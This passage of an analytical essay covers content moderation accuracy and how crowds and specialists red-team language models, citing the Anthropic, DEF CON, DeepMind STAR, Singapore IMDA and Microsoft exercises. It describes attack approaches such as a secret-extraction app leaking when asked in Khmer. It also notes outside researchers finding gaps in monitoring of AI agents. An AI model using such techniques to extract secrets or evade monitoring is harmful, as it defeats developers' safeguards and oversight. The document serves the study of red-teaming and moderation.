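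*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025) reports that the moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate. The researchers watched some of them work through screen sharing, which is better evidence than their recollections. One moderator could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps, but needed four to de-rank something, or show it to fewer people. She skipped the items marked for de-ranking, so impersonations and other content of this kind stayed up until another moderator dealt with them.

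Another moderator used software that highlighted suspicious words in yellow. Her supervisor had told her to leave no highlighted words on a profile, and the researchers saw her delete them without considering the context. The platform presumably employed a person because software can't tell a joke from an insult, but she was just deleting whatever the software highlighted.

Over time, moderators also reduced the guidelines to a list of clear dos and don'ts that they could remember, so they were applying a shorter policy that nobody at the platform had written or approved. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". Platforms deny moderators discretion so that decisions will be consistent, but moderators without enough time to follow the rules invent shortcuts, which differ from person to person.

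Sixteen interviews can't show how many wrong decisions this causes or how typical these workplaces are. But the pressures aren't unique to India. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, also describes targets for volume and accuracy combined with little tolerance for mistakes.

### What an accuracy score measures

At Cognizant, "accuracy" meant that the auditors agreed with the moderator. The company's target was 95%, but it usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. Miguel told Newton that the number was "fake", because allowing an obvious heroin sale would count as a correct decision if the auditor allowed it too.

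The score therefore measures reliability rather than validity. It can be used to detect carelessness and misread rules, but moderators can also lose marks for knowing something the auditor doesn't. If a moderator recognises a coded insult and the auditor doesn't, removing the post counts as an error, and a moderator who notices this will learn to leave such posts up.

The samples are also too small to judge individuals fairly. Suppose a moderator agrees with the auditors on exactly 95% of posts in the long run, and Facebook audits 55 of the moderator's decisions each week. Two disagreements give a score of 96.4% and three give 94.5%, so this moderator would miss the target through bad luck in about 52% of weeks. A moderator whose long-run rate was only 90% would still hit it about one week in thirteen. Cognizant employees told Newton that they could lose their jobs over a handful of errors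 in a week. Across a whole site, chance variation mostly averages out, so the score is more useful for comparing contractors than for deciding whom to fire.

A plain percentage also gives every error the same weight. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* notes that wrongly banning a user who has been inactive for years does much less harm than wrongly banning a large company that depends on the platform every day. A manager would learn more from an audit that weighted errors by harm, though somebody would have to decide the weights.

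### How often are moderators wrong?

The best-known error rate comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Business Insider India's *Facebook content moderators make 3 lakh blunders a day* (2020) reports that a centre at New York University used this to estimate 300,000 ("3 lakh" in Indian English) mistakes a day, taking one-tenth of about three million daily reviews.

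Koetsier explains in *300,000 Facebook Content Moderation Mistakes Daily, Report Says* that those reviews covered posts that software had flagged or users had reported, so the estimate doesn't mean that Facebook misjudged a tenth of everything on the site. Zuckerberg's figure is also close to the share of Cognizant's decisions that auditors disagreed with. If it came from the same kind of audit, it also measures disagreement with auditors.

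Meta's more recent figures instead measure wrongful removals. In a statement quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, the company said that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. It also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The first two figures are shares of removals, while the third divides the same mistakes by the hundreds of billions of things people posted. None of them counts violations that Meta failed to remove, so Meta could improve them all by removing only the most blatant posts.

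Both software and people make these removals. To estimate how many are correct, Meta has people label a sample. Meta acknowledges that these labelers sometimes make mistakes, so it may have two people review the same item and bring in a third if they disagree. This process can still miss mistakes that the reviewers share.

The EU has tried to make such figures comparable. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms had to publish their first reports in a common machine-readable format in early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents this as a way for outsiders to check and compare platforms' moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025.

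The reports include error rates for automated moderation systems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. Precision is the share of flagged items that really broke the rules, so it falls when there are false alarms. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system caught, so it falls when there are misses. Together, the three numbers also determine what share of the tested items broke the rules:

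share = (1 − accuracy) / (recall × (1/precision − 1) + 1 − recall)

The numerator is the number of errors per item tested. The denominator is the number of errors per rule-breaking item, with false alarms first and then misses. The last column of this table applies the formula to some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
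|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its system missed nearly half of the violations, because almost everything in the pool was harmless. TikTok's figures imply that nearly everything in its pool broke the rules, so comparing the two accuracy rates is almost useless for judging which system is better. YouTube's system apparently caught three violations in every 2,000, so few that the company may have defined recall in an unusual way. Snapchat's three numbers can't all describe the same set of items, and the company may have averaged each one separately across countries.

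Trujillo and colleagues found another reason for caution, a large mismatch in YouTube's figures. Platforms also have to record each moderation decision in a public EU database, and the totals should match their reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database had about 170,000.

These error rates don't cover human moderators. The common format has made such contradictions easier to spot, but it hasn't produced a human error rate comparable across platforms.

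### Why 70% of disputes is not 70% of decisions

Appeals Centre Europe is the richest source of data on moderation errors checked by outside reviewers. It made about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72% of them, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform didn't hand over the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. In the remaining 2,907 cases, its staff reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

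The rate was higher for hate speech. The centre reviewed 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after somebody reported them as hate speech, and decided that 1,006 (70%) broke the platform's own rules. These figures exclude default decisions.

That figure covers only decisions that somebody chose to dispute, so it doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong. GCN's *Social media platforms fail to remove 70% of hate speech content*, an Irish news story about the report, wrongly states that platforms don't remove 70% of the content people report as hate speech. Suppose a platform leaves up 10,000 reported posts and is right about 9,500 of them. Users dispute 100 of the 500 wrong decisions and 43 of the 9,500 right ones. The centre judges every case correctly and overturns 100 out of 143, which is 70%, although the platform was wrong only 5% of the time. The same overturn rate could also occur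 with a real error rate much higher than 5%.

The disputes are an unusual selection in other ways too. The centre reviewed roughly 2,100 cases of all kinds in which a platform had left content up, and three civil society organisations that focus on hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of them. These organisations know the rules and may pick clear violations, partly to gather evidence for their campaigns. Other people give up before reaching a dispute. EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* describes long, burdensome forms that discourage users from reporting illegal content.

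An overturned decision also doesn't always mean that a moderator made a mistake. The Slovak organisation digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, but most of its cases involved posts that automated filters had missed or that the platform hadn't assessed at all.

The centre's figures do show that platforms left up more than a thousand posts that broke their own hate speech rules, even after users had reported them. Platforms also wrongly removed posts. The centre overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, including 35 of 77 for hate speech. Telling moderators to be stricter wouldn't be enough to fix both problems.

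Appeals Centre Europe's newer report covers October 2025 to September 2026, overlapping the earlier period by six months. *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives an overall overturn rate of 74%, up from 59%. Platforms' decisions may have become worse, but the mix of cases also changed. The newer cases include more than 1,000 suspected scams that platforms had left up, and the centre found violations in 86% of them, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*.

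The careful review also covers very few posts. The centre's experts looked at 2,907 in a year, about as many as two of the moderators in India get through in one shift.

### The same words in different places

Some errors happen because one rule has to cover words whose meaning depends on context. At Cognizant, moderators left up a post that called somebody "my favorite" followed by a racial slur, because the policy treated it as "explicitly positive content". That exception lets friends use a reclaimed slur with affection, but it also protects somebody who uses the phrase to taunt a colleague, and a moderator who sees only the post often can't tell which it is. Banning the word outright would cover the taunt but also punish the friends.

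Historical texts and satire cause similar problems. A Facebook moderator once removed an excerpt from the US Declaration of Independence because it contains the phrase "Indian savages", and the company later made an exception for it. Recent cases at Appeals Centre Europe include satire that automated systems had removed. Recognising satire usually requires knowing whom the writer is mocking and what that person really said. HIIG adds that people can't always recognise it either. It also describes a hand gesture that signals approval in some places but is offensive in Brazil.

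Local politics can be even harder. MDI Global, one of the organisations that sent disputes to the centre, monitors ethnic hatred in Balkan communities within the EU, some of it rooted in the wars of the 1990s. A moderator who doesn't know who fought whom may read a threat as an obscure remark about history. More time wouldn't help much, because the moderator wouldn't know there was anything to look up.

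But some of the centre's cases needed no local knowledge. In March 2026, Instagram users posted comments comparing Black footballers to monkeys during and after a match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Meta's policy explicitly forbids such comparisons. By the time of its report, the centre had reviewed 20 of the disputed posts and decided that Meta should have removed all of them. A lay reviewer could have applied the existing rule correctly in a few seconds, so these cases are evidence that Meta failed to apply its rules, not that the rules were too crude.

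### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

The most detailed outside study of how such failures combine examines Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021. According to Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025), the Oversight Board had recommended an independent examination of whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to carry it out. Between September 2021 and April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the company's decisions, and analysed moderation cases in both languages.

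The problems began with automated detection, before any human reviewed a post. Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating content at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, according to passages quoted by the digital rights group SMEX. BSR also found errors in the classifiers for Palestinian Arabic that would cause them to flag innocent posts. More Arabic posts could have broken the rules, but that may not fully explain the gap.

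A flagged post then needed a moderator who could understand it. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's finding that Arabic posts may not have gone to reviewers who knew the specific dialect. Spoken Arabic varies widely between countries, so a Moroccan moderator may struggle with Palestinian slang. Meta also had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the surge in posts.

When Meta wrongly removed a post, the user received a "false" strike. Accumulated strikes made the user's other posts less visible, even if no moderator had judged them.

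One uninformed decision removed the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results for everybody. An employee of one of Meta's contractors had added it to the hashtag block list, as Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* explains. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade was on Meta's list of terrorist organisations, but al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam and was at the centre of that month's events. Almost anyone from the region would have spotted the mistake at once.

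BSR found no intentional bias but several cases of unintentional bias. It concluded, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that some of the harm to Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users resulted from Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations. That part of the harm did not come from errors. Rules against praising terrorist organisations affect Arabic speakers more when more of the listed organisations are Arab, even if every moderator applies them perfectly, so auditing moderators' accuracy would not reveal the disparity.

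BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta committed to ten, agreed to implement four in part, was assessing six and declined one. It said its response wasn't an admission of any finding. Meta was still publishing progress updates in December 2025.

A company can keep its written rules and still send Palestinian posts to people who know the dialect. But this makes moderators less interchangeable, because the company can no longer cover a shortage with any Arabic speaker. It has to find and keep enough people who know each dialect, and it will need many more of them during a crisis.

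### The case for rules

Without rules, the thousands of people in these jobs would decide by their own opinions. At the Phoenix site, one auditor walked the floor promoting the idea that the Earth is flat, a former moderator had begun to question aspects of the Holocaust, and another no longer believed that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. Moderators told Newton that the conspiracy videos they reviewed every day had gradually persuaded people. If constant exposure can change what moderators believe, a platform has a good reason not to let them rely on those beliefs when deciding what stays up.

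Detailed rules also reduce ordinary disagreement, as Röttger and colleagues found, and they make it easier to see what went wrong. Miguel's post about autistic people stayed up because of a gap in a list, and anyone who read the list could object to that gap. If moderators had used their own judgement, one might have removed the post and another left it up, and critics would have had no written rule to challenge. Appeals Centre Europe can overturn decisions only because there is a policy to compare them with.

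All of this depends on moderators following the rules, which the moderators in India often had no time to do. Chatterjee and colleagues blame strict targets and insecure jobs. Some of their proposed remedies would make the work more standardised, such as rulebooks that moderators can consult quickly, separate queues for different kinds of violation, and the same number of steps for each type of action. The moderator who kept skipping posts that needed de-ranking would have less reason to skip them if de-ranking took two clicks instead of four.

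## What do crowds and specialists each find in red teaming?

Red-teamers have to find problems themselves, while moderators judge posts they are given. A red-teamer can find nothing in 99 attempts and still have done a good job if the hundredth uncovers a serious failure that nobody at the company knew about. Average accuracy, which matters a lot in labelling and moderation, is therefore a poor measure of their work.

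Group size also matters differently in red teaming than in voting. If only one of 19 red-teamers makes a model misbehave, the group has still found the flaw, whereas a lone reviewer who recognises a coded insult in a post loses a 19-person vote by 18 to one.

Suppose n people search independently and each has a chance p of finding a particular failure. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

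1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here is what the formula gives for 300 ordinary testers and five specialists, with invented values of p:

| Kind of failure | 300 ordinary testers | 5 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone might find it (1% chance for each ordinary tester, 30% for each specialist) | 95% | 83% |
| It takes specialist knowledge (0% and 30%) | 0% | 83% |
| It takes a language that only ten of the ordinary testers speak (10% for each of those ten, 0% for everyone else) | 65% | 0% |

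The crowd does better than the specialists on the first row. Doubling the crowd to 600 people would raise its chance of success on that row to 99.8%, but its chance on the second row would stay at zero because everyone in the crowd shares the same blind spot. The specialists have a different blind spot, on the third row.

Crowds aren't always cheaper. For an hour of work, 300 people at $15 each cost $4,500, while five specialists cost $2,000 even at an attorney's rate of $400. The comparison depends on the values of p, which are hard to measure because nobody knows how many failures remain undiscovered.

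### 39,000 attacks on a chatbot

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers to attack its early models. Following open-ended instructions, workers picked a topic, tried to "make the AI behave badly" in a short conversation, and rated their own success. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 an attack. They made 38,961 attacks and considered about 35% of them successful.

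The models were far weaker than today's, but the data still show how a crowd searches. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template and changed a word or two each time, which makes sense when workers are paid per task. If a crowd of 300 searches like 50 independent people, its chance on the first row of the table falls from 95% to 39%.

The crowd did try some unexpected topics, with small groups of attacks about animal abuse and subtle kinds of misinformation. When reviewers sorted a sample of attacks using a list of 20 topics, they often needed the tag "Other".

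But nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found a class of successful attacks that doesn't appear in the crowd's data. Finding those attacks probably took familiarity with the models more than any professional qualification.

The crowd also had trouble recognising successful attacks. When four raters scored the same attacks on a five-point scale, their agreement was only 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scores to yes or no. Some workers asked the model how to make weapons or drugs, and the team didn't know whether those workers could judge the answers. Someone who isn't a chemist may find a wrong recipe as alarming as a right one. A company may therefore need specialists to check what amateurs find.

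### 2,244 people in Las Vegas

In August 2023 the organisers of a much larger exercise invited the public to test eight companies' models at DEF CON, a cybersecurity conference. Writing for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) described it as the first public event of its kind. The 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, 220 of the participants were community college students.

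According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. Models also tended to agree with people who sounded authoritative but were wrong. A user could therefore trigger the same failure by accident, and a crowd of fairly ordinary users is well placed to discover it.

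The organisers also argued that large amounts of data help separate systemic harms from unlikely ones. If a failure occurs at random in one conversation out of 1,000, it should appear about 17 times in an exercise of this size, but a specialist who holds 100 conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing it. The results couldn't be used to rank the companies, because the data didn't show whose model had produced which answer, and some models had extra safety layers while others had little safety training.

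Participants in 2023 worked through 21 set challenges. In a later, more open-ended challenge at DEF CON, participants looked for flaws that the model's documentation didn't mention, and the best single submission won a grand prize, as the winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*.

### Telling people where to look

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method meant to stop red-teamers from all searching in the same places. Software wrote separate instructions for each conversation by combining up to five settings: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 people used these instructions to hold 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models.

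This is proceduralized red teaming, and its main advantage is comparable results. Each combination of race and gender got a similar number of attacks, except for a few for which the team couldn't recruit enough people. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although neither race nor gender made a significant difference on its own. Testers who chose their own targets might have found examples of this, but they couldn't have shown the pattern so clearly.

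Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether attackers succeed more often when they belong to the group under attack. Members of the group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders carried out the rest. Members broke the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Group membership mattered more for judging the results. Annotators from the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, against about 39% for other annotators. Hate speech accounted for most of the gap. Group members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. No outside standard shows which annotators were right, though Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets should have priority in judging it.

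When two annotators clearly disagreed, a third read both explanations before deciding, and the team kept all three judgements. This care is expensive, and participants spent about as many paid hours judging attacks (1,622) as making them (1,614).

STAR also shows a gap in what all of these exercises covered. Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations each from Anthropic's crowd, DEF CON and their own project, added conversations that real users had flagged for undesired behaviour, and sorted them all into 20 clusters by subject. Two clusters, one about advice and recommendations and the other about image analysis and software, together held 44% of the conversations users had flagged but less than 1% of the red-teamers' conversations.

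Part of this gap exists because a bad recommendation can annoy a user without breaking any safety rule, and because STAR's testers couldn't upload documents. But three exercises with very different participants and instructions all mostly missed what users complained about, so adding more people to any of them probably wouldn't have helped much. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining red teaming, which identifies failures, with field tests that show how common those failures are in regular use.

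### How much do the instructions matter?

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues directly tested the effect of instructions. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from no explanation of what counted as harmful to definitions of every category.

They then took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and had an AI model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm: loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. Each version named the harm broadly, more narrowly or very specifically. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker produced 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500. Another AI model judged the answers, of which 20,812 were usable:

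| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of specificity differed by type of harm, which the overall figures don't show. High specificity worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%, but worst for the other two kinds of harm. Naming a danger the model is well guarded against may only prompt a refusal, and a narrow target also leaves the attacker fewer things to try.

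The gap between instructions with and without examples is larger, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so any other difference between those texts could explain the gap. The attackers were also AI models, and a definition that makes an AI attacker cautious might help a person who doesn't know what to look for. The main patterns did hold when a stronger model wrote the attacks.

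The kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for the choice of target model. So when a company reports that red-teamers found few problems, the reason may be what it asked them to look for, and rubrics can limit what reviewers find in the same way.

Leaving instructions open also has a drawback. Ganguli and colleagues could have told their workers that attacks involving code were welcome, but chose not to because they wanted to encourage creativity. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that specialists could treat detailed instructions as starting points, since they may find them constraining. That seems sensible for crowds too, with part of their paid time set aside for whatever the instructions leave out.

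### Caste, Khmer and old software

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) used both specialists and a crowd. In November 2024 it brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these results:

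| | Experts in person | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flags that annotators accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted flags per person | 25 | 6 |

The online participants' flags were valid just as often as the experts'. The experts averaged four times as many successful finds per person, but they were in a room together for a scheduled contest, while the online participants could log in whenever they liked over 12 days. So the comparison can't show that expertise made people more productive.

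The experts contributed something more distinctive before the contest, when they discussed which biases mattered in their countries. Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that prejudice about age in Vietnam often works against the young. Once experts have identified such a bias, many other people can look for examples of it.

Some of those examples would be hard to think of without local knowledge. In one Hindi conversation, a user complained that a neighbour's cooking smelled bad and asked which part of India she came from, and the model answered "Uttar Pradesh".

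Judging the answers also took local knowledge, and IMDA calls annotation the most difficult part of the project. In one case, a model suggested that a man from the Indian state of Bihar look for a partner in Bihar's cities. A participant flagged this as lacking regional inclusivity, but many people in India look for a partner from a similar culture. Annotators had to mark such cases as either harmful or not harmful.

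For its next exercise, IMDA invited more than 80 people from 14 countries to make simulated apps reveal secret information. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes one app that protected its secret for over an hour against 58 different techniques in English, but revealed it at once when asked a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is only one example, but speaking Khmer helped more here than skill at breaking into software, so "specialist" shouldn't just mean somebody with a security background.

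Failures need to be tested repeatedly, because the same prompt sometimes made an app leak its secret and sometimes didn't. Suppose an app leaks on one try in ten. A developer who changes something and retests once has a 90% chance of seeing no leak even if the change did nothing. It takes 29 tries to bring the chance of seeing no leaks below 5%. Repeating the prompt doesn't require an expert, and software can do most of it.

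*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that software let Microsoft's red team cover more ground and estimate how often a failure occurred. People still had to decide which risks mattered, combine weaknesses in different parts of a product, and recognise new kinds of harm. Safety benchmarks can't recognise new kinds of harm because they measure kinds that somebody has already defined.

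The team called in specialists when neither its own members nor an AI judge could assess an answer. AI judges could identify hate speech or explicit sexual content, but they were less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI judges have improved since the team wrote this in January 2025, so fewer answers probably need a specialist now.

Finding some other failures also took particular knowledge. In one video-processing product, an outdated component could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Someone chatting with the product would have had no reason to suspect this. Microsoft also worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for what testers should look for in chatbots that talk to people in distress.

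The results on language were more reassuring than Singapore's. When the team tested a model in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, its safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well, even though the later stages of its training had used only English. But all four languages are widely used, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less training data, a group that includes Khmer, need further investigation.

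Microsoft's account comes from the people who did the red teaming, and it doesn't compare them with a crowd. It is good evidence that some failures require specialists to find them, but it can't show what share of failures do.

### When the company doesn't want to know

A specialist's finding is only useful if the company acts on it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Testing often began only after the developers had built the product, sometimes just before release, when a serious flaw could delay the launch.

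One tester said his boss had hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into the system underlying an AI weather service and discovered that the defenders could not fix the weakness. Managers then ordered the team to stop its attacks.

Regulation could also narrow what red teamers search for. A risk-management expert brought in for a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the model use them. Almost anyone could have done this job, so the project was using an expert as an interchangeable reviewer, though such a list makes tests easy to repeat.

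Experts can also be poor substitutes for users. Psychologists advising a company on its therapy chatbot suggested standard assessment questionnaires, but they didn't know how people behave with a chatbot therapist. Users found the questionnaires confusing or annoying when the chatbot delivered them, and the company had to shorten them.

Not every company treated red teaming as expert work. One team consisted of four part-time interns. On another project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Ren and colleagues did only 17 interviews and found some participants through others, so their study can't show how common such arrangements are. But a junior tester who finds a fundamental flaw a week before launch is in a weak position to insist on a delay.

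More experienced insiders may be less creative. One participant said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines. Outsiders avoid this, but they need enough access to find deeper problems. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that two outside researchers with three weeks of deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

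## Can AI replace ordinary reviewers or raise them to expert level?

Once a company has written rules that a stranger can apply, it can have an AI apply them instead of a person. It can also keep the human reviewer and add an AI assistant, hoping that an ordinary reviewer with help will judge as well as an expert.

### Meta's moderators give way to language models

Meta has for years used software to detect spam and abuse and paid moderators from companies such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By May 2025, Meta was reporting that large language models were "operating beyond that of human performance" in some policy areas, as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

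Meta (2026) announced in March that it would roll out more advanced models across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. The models would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. Experts would still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). This is Braverman's separation of conception from execution, with models now doing the execution.

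Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and lets the model take over only if it consistently beats the existing process. In early tests, the models caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also caught 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, all of which the review teams had missed. Meta previously covered about 80 languages, and the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

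Language models have quickly replaced roughly half of human review requests at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta wanted to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected this to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its reason is quality. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also reports the one-half figure, but the headline applies the 90% to staff rather than to requests for some types of content.

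Meta's moderation models learned partly from human decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, so past reviewers helped train their replacements. Appeal decisions are probably better labels than first decisions because someone had a reason to review the case again. But the appeals data won't correct a kind of mistake that nobody appealed or that the second reviewer also made.

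In November 2026, several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was a mess. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), one employee repeatedly went to raise an issue with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone. The employees also said that the models struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed acceptable posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that users with complicated cases found it harder to reach somebody who could help.

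These employees mostly see the cases that go badly, so they can't say how often the models are wrong. They are more reliable about what happened to their own teams, and those accounts are worrying for Meta's design. The plan was for machines to handle routine work and people to handle difficult decisions, but people can't do their part if those decisions go to teams that no longer exist.

The only outside count comes from the monitoring group Repro Uncensored. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. This evidence is at most suggestive, because the count depends on which takedowns reach the group and doesn't show whether a person or a model made the decision.

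### What does "13% fewer mistakes" mean?

In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by Harrison Dupré, Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more violations. The statement doesn't define a mistake, and the comparison depends heavily on that definition.

Suppose human reviewers go through a set of posts that contains 1,000 violations. They find 800 and wrongly remove 100 acceptable posts. Here are two results for the AI that would both fit Meta's figures:

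| | Violations found | Violations missed | Acceptable posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 800 | 200 | 100 |
| AI, if "mistakes" means wrongful removals | 880 | 120 | 87 |
| AI, if "mistakes" also includes misses | 880 | 120 | 141 |

In the last row, total mistakes fall 13%, from 300 to 261, while wrongful removals rise 41%. Meta's wording fits the middle row better, where the AI is better on both counts. But users who complain about wrongful removals have good reason to care which row is right.

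The models could also do worse than human reviewers in some languages while doing better on average. If 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in English, the models could make 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in every other language, and the overall reduction would still be 13%.

A model with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes in total if it reviews more posts. For example, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes per post but reviews twice as many posts will make 74% more mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny, one Meta employee told the Guardian that automated systems work faster than people, so their mistakes can happen at a greater scale. Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate.

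Meta's published accounts of the tests also omit the sample sizes and who decided which answers were correct. It would help to know which humans the AI beat. If they were outsourced moderators with 20 seconds per post, the result shows that the AI can outperform rushed reviewers.

### Videos, Bluesky posts and reclaimed slurs

Outside researchers have published more detailed tests. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The task was brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable videos. A whisky company, for example, doesn't want its advertisements next to a children's story. The videos came from three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and content for children.

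The table shows how the reviewers and three of the models did. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost of 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
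| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |

Human reviewers cost about 65 cents a video, while the cheapest of the top models cost 2 cents. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed no more of the risky videos than the human reviewers did, but its precision implies around 150 false alarms, roughly ten times as many as theirs. An advertiser may not mind if false alarms rule out a few harmless places to show an ad, but a person who loses an account to one will.

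The comparison probably favors the humans. Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, a brand safety company, and they scored the models on how well they matched the answers of Zefr's own reviewers, which were treated as correct. A senior member of the same team measured the reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their reviews. The models are also old by now.

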